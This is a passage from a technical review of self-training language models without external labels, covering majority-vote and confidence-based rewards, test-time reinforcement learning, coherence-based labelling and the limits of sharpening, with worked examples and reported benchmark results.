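# Self-training of language models without external labels: stability, collapse and what counts as supervision

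## How a language model is trained on its own outputs

Self-training means repeatedly training a language model on outputs or rewards that it produced itself. Developers normally improve a model with external labels, which are correct answers or quality judgements from outside the model. In self-training, signals from the model's own outputs replace some or all of these labels. For instance, a developer may sample many solutions to a maths problem, treat the most frequent final answer as correct, and train the model to give that answer more often. Such training often raises accuracy at first and then ruins it. This failure can happen in several ways, which the literature calls collapse. Researchers often call these methods "label-free" or "unsupervised", although people may have chosen the problems, written example solutions for the prompts or supplied labels at an earlier stage of training.

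Researchers usually train a model on its own outputs because expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) adds that human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches or passes human level in some domain. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about problems that no human can solve, and points out that automatic checking does not fully remove the difficulty, since people often have to design the checker. These limits on human feedback are a reason to want self-training, but they aren't evidence that it works. It is hard to tell whether training is helping when nobody can grade the answers, so most experiments use problems with known answers, which researchers withhold during training and use to test the model.

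### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model starts with pretraining. Developers take a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's parameters so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For a text s₁, …, sₙ, training minimises the loss that Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, gives as

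L = −Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. It can often answer a question if the prompt contains a few worked examples, but it has not yet been trained to follow requests. Later training is called post-training. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers apply much the same loss as in pretraining to a smaller set of chosen prompts and responses. If these are instructions paired with good replies, the result is an instruction-tuned model.

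Fine-tuning on examples requires a full response for the model to imitate, while reinforcement learning requires only a score for whatever the model produces. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written π, because it gives a probability to every possible next token. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy for a given problem, usually some written reasoning (a "chain of thought") followed by a final answer. For a maths problem, the reward r depends only on the final answer. A small program extracts that answer and returns 1 if it matches the stored correct answer and 0 otherwise.

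Training then makes a rollout more or less probable according to its advantage, which measures how much better it did than the policy usually does on that problem. Shafayat and colleagues define the advantage of a rollout as its reward minus the pass rate, the policy's average reward on the problem. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second network of about the same size as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares each rollout with the others from the same problem. For n rollouts with rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

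Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

and every token of the rollout receives this same value. Because the comparison is only with its peers, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than related methods, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The original experiments used 64 per question. There a learned reward model scored the outputs; the description of GRPO in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has the binary reward from an answer checker instead.

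Two restraints keep the policy from moving too far. Clipping limits how much the training objective can gain from changing a token's probability on one batch of rollouts. The KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It subtracts from the objective β times the divergence between the current policy and a fixed reference model, often the model before reinforcement learning. β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in most runs by Shafayat and colleagues, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty. Papers that report using GRPO may therefore differ considerably in how strongly they keep the model close to its starting point.

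### The loop in four steps

With these parts in place, the loop is short:

1. **Sample.** The current model produces several rollouts for each problem in a batch.
2. **Score.** A procedure assigns each rollout a reward, or decides which rollouts to keep.
3. **Update.** Training changes the parameters, either by fine-tuning on the kept rollouts or by a reinforcement-learning step with the advantages.
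4. **Repeat.** The updated model produces the next rollouts.

Whether external labels enter the training reward depends on the second step. The first step does not make a method unsupervised, since ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers also trains a model on text it wrote. The third step works the same way wherever the reward came from. *DeepSeekMath* uses a similar breakdown into data source, reward function and algorithm, and notes that all the methods it compares fully trust the reward signal. It describes this as a weakness even with human labels, since about 20% of the annotations in one carefully prepared dataset of graded reasoning steps were wrong.

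The same paper tested the fourth step by comparing fine-tuning on correct rollouts from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct rollouts from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early in training, but fresh sampling was clearly better later, presumably because the model's outputs had by then moved away from the old data. The comparison used known answers throughout, so it supports fresh sampling when the scores are accurate but doesn't show what happens when they are not.

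### One problem, ten rollouts

Suppose a model produces ten rollouts for a maths problem. Four end in answer A, three in B, and one each in C, D and E.

If the stored correct answer is A, the four A rollouts receive reward 1 and the other six receive 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each A rollout has an advantage of about +1.22 and each of the others about −0.82. If the correct answer is B, the mean falls to 0.3. Each B rollout then has a larger advantage, about +1.53, because fewer rollouts are correct, and each of the others, including the A rollouts, has about −0.65. If the correct answer is one that no rollout gave, such as F, all ten rewards and advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem on this pass.

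If the stored answer is removed, the ten rollouts and the update rule stay the same, but the second step needs a substitute, such as agreement with the most common answer or the model's own confidence. With agreement as the substitute, A is rewarded in all three cases. When A is correct, the update is identical to the supervised one. When B is correct, the update makes the three correct rollouts less likely. When F is correct, the supervised update would have been zero, but this update still moves the model towards A.

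The example also separates the measures that papers report:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single rollout is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by averaging over many rollouts; Shafayat and colleagues use 32 per problem. Here it is 0.4 if A is correct and 0.3 if B is.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. If B is correct, two rollouts drawn from the ten without replacement include a B with probability 1 − (7/10 × 6/9), or about 0.53, and five do so with probability about 0.92.
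- **maj@n** is the accuracy of the most common answer among n rollouts. On this problem maj@10 is 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is.

*DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised its model's maj@k but not its pass@k. The paper concludes that training made correct answers more common among those the model could already produce, and probably did not add to the model's basic abilities.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p it is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability. With natural logarithms, the five answers above have an entropy of about 1.42. If training shifted the ten rollouts to eight A, one B and one C, the entropy would drop to about 0.64, whether or not A was correct. Papers on training usually report entropy over the next token, averaged across positions in the text. This can change independently of the variety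 of final answers, because a model can word its reasoning in many ways and still always end on the same number.

### From pseudo-labels to reinforcement learning

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They added a term to the training objective, weighted by λ, that rewards low entropy on the unlabelled examples. Classical self-training, in which a classifier's confident guesses become labels for its next round, is the special case λ = 1. On artificial two-class data, the average error was 14.1% with the entropy term, 14.9% when the classifier ignored the unlabelled examples, and 10.4% when it had every label.

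They argued that unlabelled examples help only under some assumption about how the inputs relate to the classes, in this case that the classes form well-separated groups. When they generated data whose clusters did not match the classes, tuning λ on labelled examples set it close to zero, which in effect switched the method off. A competing method without this safeguard got steadily worse as unlabelled data was added.

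Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the approach to deep neural networks, and *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits that paper with the first such use in computer vision. At every update, the network labelled each unlabelled image with the class to which it gave the highest probability. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, the error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee showed that the procedure is in effect entropy minimisation. The weight on the pseudo-labels began at zero and rose slowly, because too high a weight disturbed learning even on the labelled images. The true labels stayed in the training loss throughout, unlike in most of the later language-model loops.

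The first step for language models was to have the model write the reasoning while people supplied the answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, and a prompt containing ten worked examples. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *STaR* kept only the reasoning that reached the known correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and sampled again from the fine-tuned model. When the model got a question wrong, *STaR* added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, kept new reasoning that reached that answer, and removed the hint before training. Accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to give answers directly and 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times as large.

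STaR is a self-training loop that relies on external labels, since it keeps or discards each output by checking it against a known answer. This filter is coarse because a random guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, and *STaR* reports many correct answers with poor reasoning behind them. Sampling with more randomness made this worse. The starting model also had to perform above chance, and the loop failed with the older GPT-2 even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, adds that the method often improves accuracy but greatly worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

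In their discussion, Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a majority vote over several samples might replace the correct answer, which would let the method use questions without known answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) had introduced the vote as a way to choose an answer, without training the model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 43.0% to 69.2% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Low agreement among the samples was also a sign that the model was unsure.

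Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used the vote to select training data. They sampled 32 rollouts from PaLM for each training question and fine-tuned the model on every rollout that reached the most common answer. In the example above, this filter keeps the four A rollouts, whereas a filter by known answers would keep the three B rollouts if B were correct. On GSM8K, accuracy with a single rollout rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, and accuracy with a vote rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The researchers' explanation is that majority answers with wide support were more often right, while wrong majority answers tended to have few rollouts behind them and so added little to the training set.

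That filter didn't use correct answers, but people had written the training questions and the worked examples in the prompts. When Huang and colleagues had the model generate its own questions from ten real ones, single-rollout accuracy reached only 66.2%. They also found that the best sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 1.2 after training, compared with the usual 0.7 before it. They attributed this to a fall in the entropy of the model's outputs.

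The 2025 versions replace the single round of fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. At each step, Shafayat and colleagues took 16 problems, sampled 32 rollouts for each, rewarded agreement with the majority answer, and made one update before sampling again. They cite Zuo and colleagues as concurrent work in the same direction. Huang and colleagues generated their pseudo-labels once, with the original model, whereas the newer methods recompute them at each step with a model already trained on earlier labels. A wrong majority answer at one step can therefore gain a larger majority at the next.

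## Confidence and agreement as substitutes for correct answers

Without stored correct answers, a rollout's score has to come from the model's own token probabilities or from comparing the rollout with others in its batch. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, divide intrinsic rewards, which depend only on the model's own outputs or probabilities, into two families. Certainty-based rewards measure how confidently the model wrote a single rollout. Agreement-based rewards, which they call "ensemble-based", measure how well a rollout's answer matches those of the other rollouts.

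### Rewards from confidence

Let a rollout have T tokens y₁, …, y_T, and let pₜ be the model's distribution over its vocabulary V at position t. Three certainty-based rewards recur in the literature:

- sequence probability, usually as a logarithm: Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ);
- negative token entropy: −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), where H is the entropy defined earlier;
- self-certainty: (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T|V|)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(|V| pₜ(v)), where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

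Using sequence probability as the reward strongly favours short responses. A response of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −2.1, while a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a log-probability of about −10.3. The short response earns the higher reward even though the model gave each of its tokens a lower probability. Dividing the log-probability by length reverses the order, giving about −0.105 for the short response and −0.051 for the long one.

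Papers differ on whether to divide these rewards by the length of the response. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, sum over tokens for both sequence probability and entropy. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, average the entropy over tokens, as in the formula above. The overview by He and colleagues divides all these rewards by length, although Agarwal and colleagues did not do so in their original definitions. The difference affects training because entropy is never negative, so each extra token can only lower a summed reward.

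*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-certainty as the reward, a measure taken from earlier work on choosing among candidate answers. The paper chose it over entropy because that earlier work found it less biased towards long outputs. Self-certainty also measures something slightly different from entropy. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 raise the entropy to 0.71, but they also raise the self-certainty to 2.42. A reward for low entropy is therefore higher for the first distribution, in which the model has nearly settled on one token. A self-certainty reward is higher for the second, because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight and so depends heavily on how low the probabilities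 of the unlikely tokens are.

### Rewards from agreement

The majority-vote reward is 1 for rollouts whose final answer is the most common one and 0 for the rest. Zhao and colleagues point out that this is a plurality rule, since the winning answer does not need more than half of the votes.

A softer version groups rollouts that mean the same thing and rewards each one with the fraction of all rollouts that are in its group, |C(yᵢ)|/n. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* introduced this reward under the name EMPO and reports that it raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight maths model from Alibaba, from 33.7% to 51.6% on maths benchmarks. Another variant, Co-Reward, also samples answers to a rephrased question. A rollout gets one point for matching the most common answer to the original question and another for matching the most common answer to the rephrased one.

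The ten rollouts from the earlier example (four A, three B, and one each of C, D and E) show how much the choice matters. Each cell below gives the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

| Reward | A | B | C, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 (+1.22) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.82) |
| Size of the group | 0.4 (+0.96) | 0.3 (+0.16) | 0.1 (−1.44) |
| Two votes, rephrased question also favours A | 2 (+1.22) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.82) |
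| Two votes, rephrased question favours B | 1 (+0.65) | 1 (+0.65) | 0 (−1.53) |

If B is correct, rewarding rollouts by group size makes the correct ones slightly more likely, whereas majority vote makes them less likely. A still gains more than B under the group-size reward. Rephrasing the question helps only if the new wording changes the most common answer.

All these rewards work only when a program can compare the answers. This suits maths, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it rules out tasks such as scientific programming, where many solutions are acceptable. Certainty-based rewards, however, can be applied to any text.

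### The first results

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied majority vote to the test problems. In test-time reinforcement learning, as the method is called, a model trains on a benchmark's questions without their answers and is then tested on the same questions. For each problem, the researchers sampled 64 rollouts, took the most common answer as the pseudo-label, and trained on 32 of the rollouts with GRPO. The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. Pass@1 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or about eight more problems on average.

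The same model rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Other models gained less on AIME. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. Zuo and colleagues also found that the trained model could beat the starting model's majority vote, which they had expected to be the limit. They attribute this to taking a new vote at every step, so that the pseudo-labels improve along with the model. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others, which is evidence that the model was not merely memorising answers.

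Shafayat and colleagues used the same reward in their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), but kept training and test problems apart. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets in turn: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME papers, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They measured average pass@1 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another school competition. With the MATH and AIME training sets, SRT's peak accuracy matched that of reinforcement learning with correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, the two runs improved at a similar pace at first, but SRT reached only about 75% of the labelled run's final accuracy before declining. SRT's peak was about double the starting accuracy with all three training sets.

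Zhao and colleagues developed Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the only reward. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 MATH problems, with seven rollouts per problem. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model in per cent. LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval tests predicting a program's output.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
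|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models rewarded for self-certainty scored two to three points lower in maths than models rewarded for correct answers, but much higher in programming, although no run in the table trained on programming problems. Zhao and colleagues think self-certainty did better in programming because it rewards the whole text and not just the final answer. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it mostly wrote repetitive text before training, so part of that gain comes from learning to give a readable answer.

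Agarwal and colleagues tested three forms of entropy minimisation. EM-FT fine-tunes the model directly to lower the entropy of its own rollouts, EM-RL uses negative entropy as a reward, and EM-INF lowers entropy during generation without changing the model's parameters. They trained on 35,000 maths and 25,000 programming prompts. EM-RL did about as well as reinforcement learning that used correct answers on most tasks, and better on a few, including the AMC problems.

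A model can lose points on a benchmark by putting its answer in the wrong format, so Prabhudesai and colleagues compared their entropy method, RENT, with a reward for correct formatting alone. Across their five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% before training, 52.8% with the format reward and 57.7% with the entropy reward, so better formatting could explain about a third of the gain. Random rewards also gave 52.8%, while majority vote gave 55.9% and self-certainty 55.5%.

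These gains may need very little data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial improvements from a single unlabelled example and about ten update steps. It used a new 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data the researchers had cleared of test problems. One example can hardly teach much mathematics, so the gain presumably comes from abilities the model already had.

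Most of these papers used different models and settings, but Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained several methods on MATH under the same settings and measured average accuracy over twelve maths and science benchmarks. Their own method, SIF, refines self-certainty by ranking the tokens of each rollout by certainty, comparing rollouts at several levels of that ranking, and rewarding a rollout only if it beats at least three quarters of the others.

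| Training reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Mean self-certainty | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| SIF, last checkpoint | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Correct answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

The choice of model matters more here than the choice of reward. Every reward added at least ten points to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and none added more than three to the Llama model. Even training with correct answers helped Llama little, so its small gains are not due only to the intrinsic rewards. SIF also outperformed training with correct answers on both Qwen models, which shows that this reference run is not an upper limit.

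### When the most common answer is wrong

All these rewards rest on the premise that rollouts are more often correct when the model is more confident in them or when they agree with more of the other rollouts. Agarwal and colleagues state this premise and tested a task where the premise should not hold, predicting the values of individual people. Entropy minimisation brought no improvement there. The premise can also stop holding during training. In two of the runs by Lu and colleagues, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell to zero.

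For majority vote, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. Suppose that a problem has two possible answers and that each rollout is correct with probability ρ. The population majority is the answer that would win a vote over unlimited rollouts. A real vote, over m rollouts, can differ from it by chance. Let V be the probability of that, and let B be 1 if the population majority is itself wrong and 0 if it is right. The probability that the vote gives a wrong pseudo-label is then

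U = B + (1 − 2B)V, with V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

More rollouts shrink V quickly, but whether this helps depends on B. If ρ is 0.6, a majority vote is wrong about 32% of the time with 5 rollouts and about 2% with 101. If ρ is 0.4, the same increase raises the error from 68% to 98%, because the population majority is wrong and a larger sample finds it more reliably.

A developer can estimate the chance variation without any correct answers, because a narrow vote, such as four against three in the running example, is much more likely to flip in a new sample than a nearly unanimous one. Detecting a wrong population majority generally takes outside information, because when nine out of ten rollouts agree, the data look the same whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The bound that Wang, Wang and colleagues derive for the trained model's error therefore includes the share of problems with a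 wrong population majority, which extra rollouts do not reduce.

Their method deals only with chance variation, by making more cautious updates on problems where the vote is split. In tests with five models and six benchmarks, it equalled or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 cases. They gave every method a fixed amount of training and reported the last checkpoint, which puts rewards that help early and harm later at a disadvantage. RENT collapsed before the end in 11 of the 30 cases and majority vote in three. One of the RENT collapses occurred with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500, where Prabhudesai and colleagues had reported a rise from 76.2% to 82.3%.

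In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) try to recover a correct answer that lost the vote. They link rollouts by their answers, the similarity of their reasoning and the model's confidence, then choose the most cohesive group instead of the largest. Their analysis gives a threshold above which a correct minority wins, and shows that better-calibrated confidence lowers that threshold. But the reasoning and confidence signals also come from the model, so they can help only where they predict correctness better than the vote count does.

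Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, start from the observation that a wrong pseudo-label can still be useful. When they ran Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026, the most common answer was wrong for about 85% of the problems. On those problems, about 79% of the rollouts that disagreed with the most common answer were also wrong, so penalising them was usually right. The share of penalised rollouts that are actually wrong varies by problem. In the running example, all six rollouts that disagree with A deserve the penalty if the correct answer is F, but only three do if it is B.

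TTPO (test-time policy optimization) therefore treats the two groups of rollouts differently. It uses GRPO to penalise those that disagree with the pseudo-label. For those that agree, it gives the pseudo-label to a copy of the model and trains the original to match the copy's token probabilities. When Wang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B directly on three sets of competition problems without their answers, average accuracy rose from 38.0% to 45.2%, compared with 40.2% for TTRL. Qwen3-8B rose from 60.7% to 65.3%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, and identifying it requires the correct answers.

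### Searching for a coherent set of labels

The rewards so far treat each problem separately. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. It handles classification tasks, such as deciding whether a given solution to a maths problem is correct. Its score for a set of labels D is

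U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model can infer each label from all the others. This favours labels that follow one concept the model already has, such as mathematical correctness. But a set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict. The term I(D) counters this by counting logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true". The constant α sets the relative weight of the two terms.

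Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that have a logical link to examples already in the set.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others, and again repair contradictions.
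4. Keep the change if it raises U(D). If it lowers the score by an amount d, keep it only with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls over time so that the search becomes stricter.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to earlier examples to correct them, and finally fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM labels with "golden" ones, the reference labels of each benchmark. Models fine-tuned on ICM labels reached 77.0% accuracy at checking GSM8K solutions, against 78.1% with golden labels. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they reached 90.9%, against 92.0% with golden labels. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, they reached 68.0%, against 65.5% with crowdsourced human labels. Those human labels were fairly noisy, because each came from a single person, whereas each test label combined four people's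 judgements.

The researchers then applied a version of ICM to Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a chat assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way on human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products. Another Anthropic reward model, not people, scored the two assistants about the same on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and programming.

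ICM can bring out only concepts already salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance at finding it. They also could not rule out that Llama's pretraining data included the public benchmarks, though such contamination could not explain the result with Claude's new training data. They add that, in practice, people would still have to write the principles an assistant should follow and check that the model interprets them as intended.

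A more worrying case arises when some other concept is more salient than the truth. To test this, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built datasets for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In one, a character in the prompt agrees with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. In another, statements differ both in accuracy and in political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The researchers also tried training sets with almost no incorrect examples, and questions with no definite answer. No method was reliable on any of these challenges. They did not test ICM, but used a procedure that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. Their results suggest that standard benchmarks, where truth is usually the most salient feature, make such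 methods look safer than they are.

### A second model as the judge

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the score from a different model. The model in training, called the generator, writes a response y to a prompt x, and a fixed verifier from another developer or model family computes the probability of each token. The reward at position t is log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where q is the verifier's probability. This resembles sequence probability, but the probabilities come from the verifier, so the generator cannot raise the reward just by becoming more confident. The reward is therefore not intrinsic, and whether it still counts as label-free depends on how one regards the verifier's own training.

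Because their method needs no final answer, Gorbett and Shirazi used it for open-ended requests, with a Gemma model from Google as the verifier. Two other language models judged the results on 805 prompts and preferred the trained generator to its starting version in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, depending on the generator. For one small Qwen model, the win rate was 70.0% with the best real verifier, 63.0% when the model served as its own verifier, and still 55.8% with a verifier that had random parameters. Gorbett and Shirazi also report higher win rates than RENT on three generators, although they list as a limitation that they did not run RENT directly.

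Using a second model as a verifier removes one source of error in the reward but adds another. The verifier measures how expected a response is, not whether it is true, so long training could pull the generator towards the verifier's style and mistakes. Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge this risk but did not see it happen. However, they tested only small generators, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and did not train them for long.

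## How a loop can improve a model without new information

The gains in the previous section look paradoxical, because in most of those runs nothing outside the model indicated which answers were correct. A general argument seems to rule such gains out:

1. In a closed loop, the trained model depends only on the starting model, the unlabelled problems and random numbers.
2. Processing cannot add information. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Here X is the set of correct answers, Y is the starting model together with the problems, and Z is the trained model.
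3. A model with no more information about the correct answers cannot give more correct answers.

The inequality in the second premise is the data-processing inequality, which is a theorem. The argument fails at the third premise, because information and accuracy are different quantities. In the earlier example with two possible answers, each rollout was right 60% of the time, but a vote over 101 rollouts was right about 98% of the time. Counting votes adds no information about the world, yet it removes most of the mistakes. Conversely, a model that got every yes/no question wrong would have zero accuracy, although its outputs would fully determine the correct answers.

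Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, raise the objection and reply that self-improvement is a computational matter and not a statistical one. On their account, the model already contains the knowledge, and training makes it easier to reach. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are much more sceptical about self-improvement, but they draw the same distinction. Their example is a list of n entries containing a single 1, whose position is unknown. The whole list settles the position, but a search that has covered only b entries yields, on average,

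log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) log₂(n − b)

bits of information about it. For eight entries, inspecting four gives two of the three bits. Inspecting more gives the rest, although the list has not changed.

One argument against closed loops is that perfectly imitating a model's samples only reproduces the model. If a new model R learns to imitate samples from a model Q, its expected loss is H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R), which is lowest when R equals Q. Any improvement therefore has to come from something else in the loop, such as a rule that favours some outputs over others. Majority vote and confidence rewards are rules of this kind. Whether they steer training towards correct answers depends on the model.

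Zenil and colleagues also compared closed and open loops in a toy experiment. They took 48 hidden rules from a list of 11,250 rules that each generate a binary sequence. A learner saw eight bits of a rule's sequence and then received one more bit in each of 14 cycles.

| Source of the added bits | Accuracy on 64 later bits | Hidden rule identified |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own current rule | 53.8% | 2.1% |
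| The true sequence, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true sequence, where the learner was least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three conditions the learner's rule agreed with every bit it had accepted, so internal consistency did not indicate progress. However, the experiment cannot show that closed loops fail in general. The component the paper calls a verifier supplies true bits of the sequence, so it is a source of external labels. The closed learner also had little hidden knowledge to recover. Identifying one of 11,250 equally likely rules takes about 13.5 bits, but the learner had eight, and the bits it then generated could only agree with the rule that produced them.

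Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a language model's situation. With the observed data fixed at 16 bits, methods that searched an explicit list of rules predicted better when they could search more of the list. The best of them reached 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same bits. The list always contained the true rule, so these methods had useful background knowledge, and the extra search allowed them to use it.

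### Sharpening

Sharpening moves a model's probability towards the outputs that it already scores highly. In the definition by Huang, Block and colleagues, the starting model assigns a score to each response, and a fully sharpened model gives the response with the highest score. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability of the whole response.

A model may need training to give its own most probable response because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. Ten continuations are equally likely after *a*, so each of those responses has probability 0.06. After *b*, one continuation has probability 0.9, which gives that response a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with *a* and misses the most probable response. In general, finding the most probable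 response is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, but computing the probability of a given response is easy.

The developer can get round this by sampling N responses to each prompt, keeping the one to which the starting model gives the highest probability, and fine-tuning the model on the kept responses. The new model then tends to produce in one attempt what previously required generating N responses and comparing them. Huang, Block and colleagues call a model (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of prompts, it gives the starting model's most probable response with probability at least 1 − δ. If that probability exceeds one half, greedy decoding is certain to find the response.

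The cost depends on how often the starting model already produces the response in question. For a most probable response y*(x) to prompt x, the paper defines the coverage coefficient

C = E[1/π(y*(x) | x)],

averaged over prompts. In the example above, 1/0.36 is about 2.8. If the best response had a probability of one in a million, the figure would be a million. The researchers prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can escape this dependence, but only under further assumptions about the model.

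These theorems concern the most probable response, which may be wrong, so they don't establish that sharpening raises accuracy. Experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues mostly suggest that it does. Correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination of model and task for which they plotted both. Choosing the most probable of 50 responses always beat taking one at random, though it did not always beat greedy decoding. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of sampled responses grew. One cause was that a weak model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness, and another was that summing log-probabilities favours short responses.

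Fine-tuning on the selected responses raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini relative to greedy decoding by 19.2% on MATH, but by only 1.8% on GSM8K. The researchers chose combinations of model and dataset where selection without training had looked promising, and they report the best checkpoint of each run. Their results are evidence that a model can gain the benefit of selection through training, but they provide little evidence of how often selection helps.

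### When checking is easier than answering

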